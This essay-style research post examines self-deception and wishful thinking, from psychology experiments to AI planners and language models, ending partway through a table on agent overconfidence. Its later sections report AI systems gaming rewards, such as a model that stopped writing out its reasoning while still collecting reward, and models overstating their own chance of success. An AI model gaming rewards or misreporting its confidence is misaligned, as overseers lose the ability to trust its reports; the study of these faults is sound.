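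The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that believing your own false story helps you deceive others, because a person who knows they are lying may sweat or sound nervous. Mele observes that this is a poor explanation of why people would evolve to know the truth unconsciously, since the unconscious knowledge might make them sweat too. Alexander adds that such explanations tell us why self-deception is useful but not how the brain does it. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that this social benefit explains at most some everyday cases, since people can play *Civilization* past bedtime without needing to deceive anyone else.

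### Cold water and healthy hearts

Psychologists have tried to show that people hold two contradictory beliefs when they deceive themselves. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some said that their own voice wasn't theirs, even though their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise their own voice. Mele replies that skin may respond to a familiar voice before the person has any belief about whose it is. Another team found similar skin responses to the voices of acquaintances.

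In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, and then to do it again after some exercise. Between the two attempts, the students learned about two supposed types of heart, one of which meant a longer life. Half were told that people with the better heart could tolerate more cold water after exercise, and the other half that they could tolerate less. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of the better heart.

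Keeping an arm in water for longer doesn't improve the heart, so the students were producing a supposed sign of a healthy heart without making their hearts any healthier. *Self-Deception In Psychology* (Dean, 2023) reports that 29 of the 38 denied having intentionally changed how long they kept their arms in the water, and 9 admitted it. About 60% of those who denied it thought they had the healthier heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

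We would expect this if denying the effort let students treat the result as good news, but the two groups are small. If the percentages represent 17 of 29 students and 2 of 9, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. The change in tolerance is better evidence than the difference in what the students then concluded.

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele accepts that they tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but thinks their behavior can be explained without the hidden belief. The students only had to want a healthy heart and believe that a longer or shorter time would be a sign of one. People often don't know why they are doing something. A woman may go to law school because she thinks it would make her parents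 love her, while believing she is simply interested in law.

Later experiments have found similar denials. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) gave women reason to think that their pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. The women's tolerance shifted in the favourable direction, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite. Fernbach and colleagues propose that people divide their belief between two explanations of their behaviour, that they chose it and that it was out of their control, and give more weight to whichever suits them.

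Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) argue in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that this kind of self-deception only works if it is unclear how much control the person has. Most people think they can't control when pain becomes unbearable, so a student can easily overlook the extra effort. If raising the left hand were the supposed sign of a healthy heart, every student could do it, and hardly any would be reassured.

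A writer's daily word count depends on how hard the scene is as well as how fast she writes. Suppose a writer wants to know whether she has become faster, and on Monday she happens to pick the easiest scene in her book. She writes 3,000 words and concludes that her pace has improved. She couldn't have decided to believe this, but she could pick the scene, and it is easy for her not to ask why she picked it.

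### High scores from stolen answers

In *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011) report four experiments on people who could cheat on a test. Those who cheated got higher scores and expected to do equally well on a later test. They seem to have taken their high scores as a sign of ability.

Suppose a man would score 50 out of 100 on a test honestly, scores 70 by looking at the answers, and is about to take a second test without them. He knows that he looked at the answers, so he should predict about 50. He may tell the researchers 70 only because he is embarrassed to admit that he cheated. But Chance and colleagues found that people still made inflated predictions when doing so cost them money. This is good evidence that they believed their predictions, for the same reason that a bet is better evidence of belief than an announcement.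 People also expected that they would cheat, but not that they would deceive themselves afterwards.

A less interesting explanation is that seeing an answer makes a question look easy. Someone who reads that the capital of Australia is Canberra may feel that they would have got it anyway, even if they have no motive to think themselves clever. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence that motives matter too. Among people who had the answers, those generally more inclined to see themselves too favourably made more inflated predictions.

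In the later experiments, self-deception faded only when people repeatedly took tests on which they couldn't cheat, and this experience didn't make them less likely to deceive themselves the next time they had the chance. They also seemed to give more weight to feedback that flattered them than to feedback about their real ability. A writer who misses one deadline may therefore learn less from it than she should, especially if she meets the next one with a lot of help from her editor.

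The same team ran both sets of experiments. Two of its members, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, also co-authored a different paper on dishonesty. The journal that published the 2011 experiments retracted that paper in 2021 over fabricated data. The retraction makes it more valuable for other researchers to replicate the experiments on cheating, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them.

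### Deceiving oneself on purpose

Someone who knows how self-deception happens might try to use it. The writer in the last set of examples would have liked to be confident at her desk and accurate when deciding whether to pay for a later slot at the printer. Nate Soares's essay "Dark Arts of Rationality" (2014) recommends something close to this. It defends deliberate compartmentalisation, which means keeping a useful false belief in one part of one's thinking while another part keeps track of the truth.

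Yudkowsky is much more doubtful. He distinguishes believing something from believing that one believes it, which suggests that a person who tries to deceive herself may achieve only the second. In "Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive" (2009), he argues that people shouldn't even expect the attempt to succeed. If the writer says, "I've made myself believe that I'll finish," she seems to know that the belief came from her own efforts and not from anything about the book.

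To see which of them is right about the writer, we could offer her a bet while she is telling herself that the book is certain to be ready. If she still puts her chance at 20%, she has no false belief in a separate compartment. She has accepted success for the purposes of writing, or put herself in a hopeful mood, and she could do either without deceiving herself. Soares's technique might then help her a good deal, though not by changing what she expects.

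If she would bet as though her chance were 90%, she really does have a different expectation at her desk. She then has to keep that expectation separate from her accurate one, but much of her life involves both. The printer may ring while she is writing, or she may have to decide at her desk whether to cut a chapter. Cutting it makes sense if her chance is 20%, but not if it is 90%. She would need to notice that this decision called for the accurate estimate, and while she was sincerely 90% confident she would have no particular reason to.

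An agent who kept a separate part of her mind confident that her plan would succeed still wouldn't be believing at will, because she would have to create that confidence indirectly, perhaps by repeating encouraging phrases or working in a special place.

### Making it easier to be wrong

People do sometimes look for flaws in their plans, and Byrnes thinks one of the two main ways to encourage this is to make being wrong less unpleasant. He mentions the advice to "keep your identity small", which means not treating too many of one's opinions as part of who one is. He also mentions the Litany of Tarski, in which a person tells themselves that if something is true, they want to believe it is true, and if it is false, they want to believe it is false. A third suggestion is to leave a line of retreat by working out how one would cope if the unwelcome thing were true, before asking whether it is.

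The writer could leave herself a line of retreat by assuming for ten minutes that the book will be late. She would work out what the delay would cost, write the email to her editor, and look up the price of a later slot at the printer. None of this is evidence that she will be late. But once she knows that she could cope, she has less reason to avoid finding out whether she will be.

Byrnes also suggests making the search for flaws attractive in itself. People can take pride in always asking how their plans might fail, imagine the benefits of the habit, and spend time with others who admire it. In the earlier example, looking for ways to be late had a valence of −6, of which −5 came from the thought of being late. If her line of retreat reduces that −5 to −2, and pride in being careful adds 4, the search's valence rises to +1, and she may keep looking until she finds all ten dangers.

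Both remedies change belief indirectly, as self-deception does. The writer can't choose to expect a 35% chance of success any more than she can choose to expect 73%. But she can change how it feels to look for problems, and once she finds them, her world model will lower the estimate automatically.

For some questions, people learn to do this without advice. Byrnes points out that hardly anyone engages in motivated reasoning about whether they have packed an umbrella, because a person who gets it wrong soon gets wet. It is more common about politics, where a mistaken voter usually suffers no direct consequences. Byrnes thinks prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help a little if they became more popular. The writer could give her own mistakes quick consequences by predicting her word count every Sunday and paying a friend $20 whenever she falls more than a fifth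 short. By the end of January, she would have lost money several times and would probably be making more modest predictions.

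## How strong is wishful thinking in experiments?

If people deceive themselves mainly through the way they handle evidence, desire should change their expectations very little when the evidence is clear and mistakes soon come to light, and more when the evidence is ambiguous or slow to arrive. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) drew on extensive social psychology research to argue that people need a reasonable-seeming justification before they can reach the conclusion they want. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and work out a theory about why people with her personality tend to succeed. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

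Critics in the 1970s objected that the results of every experiment on motivated reasoning had another explanation. A student with good marks, for example, has reason to expect more of them, whatever she wants. To separate the effect of desire from that of evidence, researchers have to vary what people want while keeping their evidence the same.

### Guessing a card and judging its chances

Surveys of voters can't show how much desire affects belief. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Desire may have influenced both groups' predictions. But what a voter knows about a candidate can affect both whether she likes him and whether she thinks he will win, and some people support a candidate because they expect him to win. *The Influence of Outcome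 Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviews only experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control.

Most of these experiments used games of chance. In a 1951 experiment, children drew cards from packs after learning what proportion were picture cards. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none of them did if it would lose them a point. Undergraduates in a 1953 version were much less biased. Across all the packs, 61% expected to draw a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% did when it would lose them points.

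Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. The odds would differ by about that much if 40% of people predicted a card when it would lose them money and 60% predicted it when it would win them money.

The effect virtually disappeared when people judged how likely an outcome was instead of predicting it. In nine samples with a total of 286 people, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by an average of only 0.01 standard deviations. Some of the samples came from experiments in Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu's "The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect" (1995), in which people judged the probability that a random draw from a visual display or a jar of beads would produce a certain colour. They had money at stake on the colour drawn, and the most accurate judge won a prize. Wanting a colour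 made no significant difference to its judged probability in two of the four experiments, and people were slightly pessimistic in the other two.

A person can predict the outcome she wants without believing it is more likely. If half the cards in a pack are marked, someone who has to guess "marked" or "unmarked" has no reason to favor either answer. She may as well name the kind of card she wants, while still thinking her chance of drawing it is 50%. The bias in predictions tended to be largest for even chances, though the trend wasn't statistically reliable. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments testing a "biased-guessing" account of this kind, and the results supported it.

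A few results don't fit this pattern as well. In one experiment, people could win a hamburger by picking the winning card out of ten, and hungry people were more confident of picking it than people who weren't. Bets are a better test of what people expect than guesses are, and three of the four betting studies in the review found that people bet more on outcomes they wanted. But one of these studies had stakes of at most 50 cents and found a clear effect only when the chances were even. People may bet a few extra cents for the pleasure of backing the card they hope for, even if they don't think it is more likely to come up.

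In five samples with 409 people, outside games of chance, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. If the standard deviation of people's estimates were 15 percentage points, that would be a rise of 3 points.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that predictions are harder to distort than many other judgements because people know that events will prove them right or wrong. Someone who predicts that a card will be red finds out when it is turned over, whereas someone who overrates his own kindness may never find out. People may also keep their hopes down to avoid disappointment. But rewarding people for accuracy, or just telling them to be accurate, made little difference to their predictions. The odds ratio was 2.09 with such encouragement and 2.31 without it, although there were too few studies to rule out a larger difference.

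### Reading a pattern that may bring a shock

Games of chance may be a poor place to look for wishful thinking. Someone who knows that five cards in ten are marked can hardly justify putting the chance of drawing a marked one at anything but 50%, so on Kunda's view she cannot believe what she likes. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, gave people evidence that was harder to interpret.

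In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam sat with one wrist connected to a device that gave electric shocks. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to report whether it tilted left or right. In some trials a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of a shock, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers had no effect on whether they got a shock, and they could earn money for accuracy. They were right 72.3% of the time when the tilt carried no risk of a shock and 68.6% when it did. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patches and about 2.5 points for the easier ones, though the smaller gap could have been due to chance.

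Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap was about 17 points among 221 people who judged a single patch, and about 4 points among 426 people who had to combine information from eight patches. It was about 8.5 points among 407 people who judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. In every experiment, the gap widened as the patterns became harder to read.

This fits the prediction that the same bias changes an estimate more when the evidence is weak, as in the writer's bad weeks. If a wish divides the odds of the unwelcome answer by 1.4, it lowers an estimate of 70% to 62.5%, but an estimate of 99% only to 98.6%.

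Paying people more for accuracy often didn't reduce wishful thinking. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 in the shock experiment had no significant effect on the bias, and neither did raising it from 5p to £10 in the experiment with eight patches. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but the patch had already disappeared, so they couldn't look at it again.

The dots stayed on screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. These groups may have differed in other ways, since people chose whether to count. Those who sometimes counted provide better evidence, because their bias shrank when the bonus was larger. Kunda describes similar findings from research on first impressions and blame. Telling people they would have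 to justify their judgements reduced their biases only if they heard this before they saw the evidence.

A writer who would win $1,000 for accurately forecasting her finishing date might therefore gain little by thinking harder about what she already has in mind. The prize would help more if it got her to open the folder of old contracts.

Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost. In that case, a larger bonus should have directly reduced the bias, and a larger loss should have increased it. But raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious without significantly increasing their bias. The researchers therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a certain point but not beyond it, and clearer evidence brings that point closer. This is much like Byrnes's distinction between constraints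 and choices, except that here desire automatically biases belief as far as the evidence allows.

The bias in these experiments probably affected what people believed, not just what they said. In the shock experiment, people also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that made it in their interest to answer honestly, and their stated beliefs showed a similar bias. The result also qualifies the earlier claim that people can't see what they want to see. Alexander's investor doesn't mistake a red arrow for a green one, but he might see an arrow as green if its colour were between the two and it flashed for only 0.15 seconds.

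It is less clear that wishes for good things have this effect. In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same possible earnings, but half started with £16 and could lose 50p at a time, while the others started with nothing and could gain 50p. The first group showed a bias of about 14 points. The second group was about 5 points *less* accurate when the pattern meant a gain. Some people in the second group may have been insuring themselves, since a person who says "no gain" and is right has a chance of a bonus as consolation. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly offered gains, which may be why they found so little wishful thinking. A writer who already thinks of her delivery payment as hers may be more prone to wishful thinking than one who thinks of it as a prize.

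### A whole season of being wrong

The people judging patterns got little feedback on their answers, but a shock or a loss did tell them that the pattern had been the bad one. They were no less biased just after a shock or a loss, which suggests that more feedback might not have reduced their bias.

Sports fans get much more feedback. Massey (2011) suggested that experience could make people better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic, because what fans learn about the teams also gives them more reasons to favour their own. The results over a season supported this. Fans were as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks, even though they had incentives to be accurate and saw how their predictions turned out.

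Quick feedback can restrain desire and still fail to correct a fan's bias, because the results of games are less informative than they look. Suppose her team has an even chance in each of its 16 games, and she puts its chance at 60% every time. She expects 9.6 wins, and on average it will win 8. Luck alone typically moves the total by about 2 in either direction, so a season of 8 wins gives her little reason to think she was biased. She can also blame each defeat on an injury or the referee. By contrast, someone who wrongly decides not to take an umbrella can discover the mistake in one wet afternoon. Feedback therefore has to be clear as well as quick, and a single game, like a single missed deadline, is weak evidence about whether a forecast of 60% was too high.

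### When will the thesis be finished?

Krizan and Windschitl left out outcomes that people can influence, because someone who wants such an outcome may work harder for it and so have good reason to expect it. This also excludes almost every plan, including the writer's.

The best-known evidence on plans comes from Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross's "Exploring the 'Planning Fallacy'" (1994). The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned while knowing that similar projects usually run late. The researchers asked psychology students to forecast when they would finish their final-year theses, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Most finished later than they had forecast, and on average they overran even the pessimistic date.

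Part of an average overrun can occur without any bias. A thesis due in five weeks can be months late but not months early, so a few long delays will raise the average. But if the students had given dates they were equally likely to meet or miss, about half should have finished on time.

The students presumably wanted to finish soon, but Buehler, Griffin and Ross explained their forecasts mainly by what people consider when they predict how long a task will take. People think about the steps ahead of them and seldom about how earlier tasks went. In another of their experiments, people made more realistic forecasts after the researchers had them relate their past experience to the task. A student who considers only the steps in her plan won't allow for a broken laptop or her supervisor's holiday, even if she doesn't care when she finishes. Like the planner who thought of only three dangers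 out of ten, she has missed some of what could go wrong, but not necessarily because she found it unpleasant to keep looking.

To measure how much desire adds to people's optimism, researchers could offer half of a group $500 for finishing within a month. The money might make those people work faster, so an earlier forecast wouldn't by itself be wishful. But if the offer moved their forecasts ten days earlier and their actual finishing dates only three days earlier, greater effort wouldn't explain the other seven days. Without a comparison of this kind, late theses show that people expect too much of their plans, but not that wanting the plans to succeed is the cause.

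### Good news, bad news and random error

Another line of research seemed to show that desire affects how people learn. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their own chance of various misfortunes, told them the average rate of each, and asked them to estimate again. When the average was better than they had expected, people changed their estimates more than when it was worse. If this is how people generally learn, a writer will revise her forecast more after a good week than after a bad one, and will become more optimistic even if the good and bad weeks balance out.

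Critics replied that an unbiased person can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of an illness is 30%, and knows that her family history doubles her odds. She should put her own risk at 46%. If she learns the average is 20%, she should lower her estimate by 13 percentage points, to 33%. If she learns it is 40%, she should raise her estimate by only 11 points, to 57%. She follows Bayes' rule both times, but she changes her estimate more after the good news. Someone whose odds were half the average would show the opposite pattern, so the result can depend on which people and which illnesses a study includes.

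It can also be unclear what counts as good news. An average of 40% is lower than the woman's estimate of 46%, so a researcher who compares only those two figures will classify it as good news. But she had thought the average was 30%, so she should be more worried than before.

Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) and Jason Burton and colleagues (2022) found the same uneven updating for events that people neither want nor fear. Desire can't explain the pattern there, and we don't need it to explain the original results either. People may still learn more from good news in some situations, but this method is a poor way to test this.

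*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes an older example of the same difficulty. In the 1960s, researchers drew coloured chips from one of two bags, such as one with 60% red chips and one with 40%, and asked people how sure they were which bag the chips came from. People adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule required. The cause is still not fully settled. People seemed reluctant to give up earlier opinions, but random error in their answers may account for some of the shortfall.

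Random error can also look like optimism. Imagine a group of authors who each have a 5% chance of meeting a deadline. Half of them overestimate it by 10 points and say 15%. The other half would underestimate it by 10 points, but they can't say −5%, so they say 0%. The average estimate is 7.5%, so the group seems too hopeful although nobody's wishes have affected anything. If the chance were 95%, the same errors would make the group look too gloomy.

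The experiments with shocks and losses largely avoid this problem, because each kind of pattern was safe in some trials and dangerous in others. Random mistakes would lower accuracy equally in both kinds of trial. The study of students' theses has no such comparison, so it shows that the students were optimistic more clearly than it shows why.

### Should a belief depend on the cost of error?

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a formal model in which desire affects belief even though the brain begins with an unbiased estimate. In the model's first stage, the brain unconsciously uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. In the second stage, still unconsciously, it works out how valuable it would be to accept each one:

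value of accepting a hypothesis = (probability that it is true × value of accepting it if true) + (probability that it is false × value of accepting it if false)

The person then consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest value. In Rigoli's example, someone's evidence gives a 20% probability that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting this hypothesis is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the hypothesis has a value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax is worth only 2, she ends up believing in climate change, even though her brain's estimate of its probability is only 20%. Her confidence is the difference between the two values, 1.6.

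Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, except that Pascal recommended the calculation and Rigoli thinks people already do it without knowing. In another of his examples, the consequences are social. Sally's friends ridicule anyone who worries about the climate. She wants them to admire her, so she comes to believe there is nothing to worry about, even after a respected climatologist has made her brain's first estimate more worrying.

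The only benefits and harms that matter in the model are those of *holding* a belief, so it doesn't predict that people will generally believe what they would like to be true. Suppose an oil executive would be richer if climate change were a hoax, whatever she believed about it. That adds the same amount to the value of believing it's a hoax as to the value of believing it's real, so it doesn't affect which she believes. Rigoli thinks this fits the mixed evidence for optimism in studies like Bar-Hillel and Budescu's.

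He finds better support in a 2009 experiment by Adam Harris and colleagues. People read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly, and estimated the probability that the child would pick a poisonous one. Those who read that the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their estimate gave higher probabilities than those who read that he could do nothing. Underestimating the risk would be a much worse mistake when he could put up a fence, because he might then decide not to.

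But if a high estimate gets a fence built, a sensible participant may exaggerate without being any more convinced, as someone might say "I think I left the oven on" to get a friend to go back and check. We could test this by also letting participants bet on the outcome in private, with no effect on the father's decision. If their bets were the same in both versions of the story, only their reports would have changed. We could test Sally the same way, since she might drop her scepticism when her friends couldn't hear her.

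Rigoli acknowledges that some other theories treat the decision as a conscious choice of which beliefs to express. In his own model the decision is unconscious, and the person sincerely experiences its result as true. If so, the result is a belief as he defines it, a hypothesis consciously accepted with some degree of confidence. But it is an odd guide to action, because it already takes into account how bad an error would be. Suppose the writer's evidence gives her a 5% chance of being late, so that, as before, she shouldn't pay $200 for a later slot at the printer. If she raised her estimate to 20% because lateness is expensive, and then multiplied it by the $2,000 that a late book would cost her, she would be counting the expense twice. The average cost would seem to be $400, and she would pay for the later slot.

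The experiments with shocks and losses also pose a problem for Rigoli's model. The model can allow for the bias that Engelmann and colleagues found, because believing that a pattern is safe brings relief. But it also implies that a stronger motive to be accurate should reduce the bias, and in most of their experiments a much larger bonus did not reduce it. Rigoli could reply that value rises more and more slowly with money and eventually reaches a ceiling, so £10 may not feel 200 times as good as 5p.

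He already uses a ceiling on how much money can be worth to someone to explain why nobody could believe that Vladimir Putin is president of the United States, even for a billion dollars. But a ceiling isn't enough by itself. If the money is worth at most 10 to someone, and being right about who is president is worth only 5, the model still predicts that she will believe Putin is president. It gives the right answer only if being right is worth about as much to her as the largest possible bribe. Kunda's explanation is simpler. A person who can't find any reason to think that Putin is president can't believe it for any amount of money.

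Even if Rigoli's model is correct, it doesn't give the writer a way to choose her expectation, because she can't consult the unconscious calculation or enter new values into it. She would also still have the estimate from its first stage. If that estimate still determined how she bet on her deadline, it would be a better measure of what she sincerely expected than her conscious belief.

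## Can artificial agents think wishfully about their plans?

People can't redesign the way they learn, but the engineer who builds an artificial agent can choose what trains its forecasts. The limit on willed belief may therefore apply to some artificial agents and not to others.

A delivery robot might have a world model that learns how long each street takes only from prediction error, and a separate part that learns from reward which route to choose. If the engineer doubles the reward for arriving by noon, the robot may choose a different route, but its forecast for each route stays the same. The robot could still become too hopeful by influencing what evidence it sees, for example by learning to avoid streets where it would find out about delays.

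Now suppose the engineer also lets customers' ratings train the forecasts, and customers like a robot that sounds confident. A forecast of 90% earns better ratings than one of 20%, so training gradually raises every forecast, whatever the traffic. The robot still doesn't choose what to expect, but it could if the engineer added a command that let it write any number into its own world model. It could then expect success whenever that was useful. Hieronymi would say that the robot was making itself believe rather than believing at will. Even so, it would have the power that the writer lacks, and that power would make it harder to choose between plans.

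### Assuming success in order to plan

One established way of planning can produce a subtler version of this fault. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a method in which the planner assumes that it has succeeded and then infers what it probably did. For example, the writer would assume that her book came out on time, infer that she probably worked most mornings, and so plan to work most mornings. The method is attractive because engineers can choose actions using the good tools statisticians already have for inferring hidden causes from known results.

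In a world without chance, this works well. Each action has exactly one result, so assuming success can rule out some actions but can't change the planner's view of where any action leads. When chance matters, the planner also draws conclusions about its luck. If *s* is the present situation, *a* is an action and *s′* is the situation that follows, its view of what follows becomes

p(*s′* | *s*, *a*, success) ∝ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × p(success | *s′*)

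where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the ordinary forecast. The second gives extra weight to outcomes that make success likely.

Suppose a bet wins 1% of the time, and the plan is certain to succeed after a win but has a 0.1% chance of succeeding after a loss. The probability of winning and succeeding is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the probability of losing and succeeding is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. A planner that conditions on success would then calculate its chance of winning as 0.01 ÷ 0.01099, or about 91%.

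This figure is correct for someone who hears that a gambler went home rich and infers that he probably won his bet. But it is a very bad forecast of what will happen if the planner places the bet now.

The error also affects what the planner does. In Levine's framework, the probability of success is the exponential of the reward, so a win here has a reward of 0 and a loss has a reward of ln 0.001, or −6.9. The bet is worth −6.8 on average, so a cautious alternative that always yields −5 would be better. But the planner that assumes success values the bet at ln 0.01099, or −4.5, and so chooses the bet. As Levine explains, one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when the other outcomes are likely and terrible. The planner behaves as though it had some control over the dice as well as its own actions.

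Levine's repair holds the outcome model fixed. The planner still looks for the pattern of actions that best fits the assumption of success, but it has to keep the ordinary forecast of what each action leads to. The value of an action changes from

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + log E[exp *V*(*s′*)]

to

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*s′*)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *V* is the value of the next situation, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The bet's value falls to −6.8, below the cautious alternative. Both versions deliberately keep some randomness in the planner's choices, so in this example it would bet about 62% of the time before the repair and about 14% afterwards.

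The unrepaired planner makes the mistake that one commenter suspected the *Civilization* player's brain of making, which is to let a preference for pleasant outcomes change the probabilities it assigns to them. A planner can therefore make this mistake, whether or not brains do. Engineers soon became familiar with the problem and its remedy. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) describes both in an appendix, as background to its work on planners with deliberately pessimistic beliefs about outcomes.

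### Mistaking luck for skill

A related fault appeared in agents that hardly plan. Engineers train these agents on records of past games to predict which action a player took, given the situation and the player's final score. They then ask the agent for a high score, and it takes the actions that usually preceded high scores in the records.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this goes wrong in a simple gambling game. A safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles is equally likely to pay 1 or lose 6, so it loses 2.5 on average. Suppose the records contain each action equally often, and an engineer asks the agent for a score of 1. Among the games that ended with that score, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. The agent copies these proportions, and its average score is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5, or about −0.17. More records wouldn't help,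 because the lost gambles never appear among the games that scored 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably reach a goal only if learning that a past player reached it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that meet this condition and labels each game with its group's average score, so a lucky gamble counts as −2.5 instead of 1. In three games where the best possible average score was 1, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

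The original agents acted as wishful thinkers would, but they probably did not expect to win, since they never forecast the result of an action. Standard tests had mostly hidden the fault because they used games that involved little chance.

Some theorists would deliberately build a belief in success into an agent. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, like active inference, treats a goal as a kind of prediction, something the agent expects to happen through its own actions. This definition leaves out distant goals that an agent at first thinks unlikely, such as winning an Olympic medal. The post suggests that future Olympians have a "drive", which it models as a bias towards believing they will win. The bias is so strong that their other beliefs, such as what they expect to eat and how much they expect to train, change to fit it.

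An athlete controls her diet and training, so adjusting her predictions about them could help her win. But she could also support the belief that she will win by underrating her rivals. An agent with this kind of drive would need a rule about which beliefs to adjust, and Levine's repair suggests adjusting only predictions about the agent's own actions. The post has no complete mathematical model yet, so it is hard to tell whether the agent could follow this rule and keep its drive.

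### Would every capable agent have some motivated reasoning?

Byrnes doubts that good design can remove motivated reasoning altogether. Some evolutionary psychologists think people have it because evolution favoured reproduction over accuracy, which would make it a peculiarity of human brains. Byrnes thinks it is more fundamental, and divides future AI systems into two cases:

- If an AI can apply all its intelligence and motivation to improving its own thinking and choosing what to learn from, its desires will affect what it examines, and so what it comes to believe.
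- If it can't, Byrnes finds it hard to believe that it will ever do innovative science as well as people do. His examples are GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that works by searching through possible programs.

He therefore accepts that someone could build an AI whose desires never affected its beliefs, but he expects that it would be less competent or learn more slowly.

The argument for the first case is good, but it establishes only some susceptibility. This might be very small if, for instance, the delivery robot had a separate explorer that was rewarded only for finding the streets its world model predicted least accurately. The second case rests on a judgement that Byrnes made in 2023. Language-model agents now choose which files to read and which commands to run, so they no longer clearly belong in that case.

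Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that the first case depends on a limitation of human brains. People can't easily change how they assess a thought to suit the occasion, but an AI might have settings that let it do so. People also can't lose themselves completely in a hypothetical situation, probably because ancestors who did were killed by predators, but an AI could simulate one in full.

In the earlier example, looking for problems had a valence of −6, which put the writer off, and −5 of that came from the thought of being late. An AI might reverse the sign of the −5 whenever it was looking for flaws. The search would then have a valence of +4, so the AI would keep looking. When it returned to choosing a plan, it would switch the sign back so that lateness counted against a plan again.

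Byrnes replied, with low confidence, that this probably wouldn't work. He suspects that planning and looking for flaws can't be cleanly separated, and that being able to mix them is useful. An agent also has to decide how much time to spend on each, so it needs a common measure of their value. With the sign reversed, a writer would find thinking about lateness so rewarding that she might never get back to her book. Byrnes would prefer the AI to learn good habits of thought, as a person might from a book on reasoning. He thinks a successful version of Steiner's design would end up almost the same as an AI with such habits.

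A reward can favour accuracy, unlike the ratings that spoiled the delivery robot's forecasts, which rewarded confidence. One common rule scores each forecast as 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the writer's real chance of success is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.84 on average and a forecast of 90% scores only 0.35. Carl Shulman suggested training AI systems to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. Byrnes thought this was a perfectly good idea as one motivation among several, but not as the only one. He also expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and train itself to form them.

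Some evidence suggests that rewarding accuracy improves forecasts, at least for other people's plans. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of written reasoning was 37.5% accurate, which rose to about 71% after further training by reward. Partway through training, another version stopped writing out any reasoning but still received the reward for correct formatting. Reward can therefore improve a forecast without improving the reasoning meant to support it.

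### Can language models predict their own success?

The delivery robot keeps its forecasts and choices in separate parts, but in a language model they are less clearly separated. Developers first train the model to predict text. If they then train it by reward, the same network produces its forecasts, reasoning and actions, so a reward for one can change the others.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models, before each of 1,140 short programming tasks, how likely they were to succeed. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't. On 499 longer tasks, the researchers asked again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they worked, and only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became much less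 overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 harder software tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
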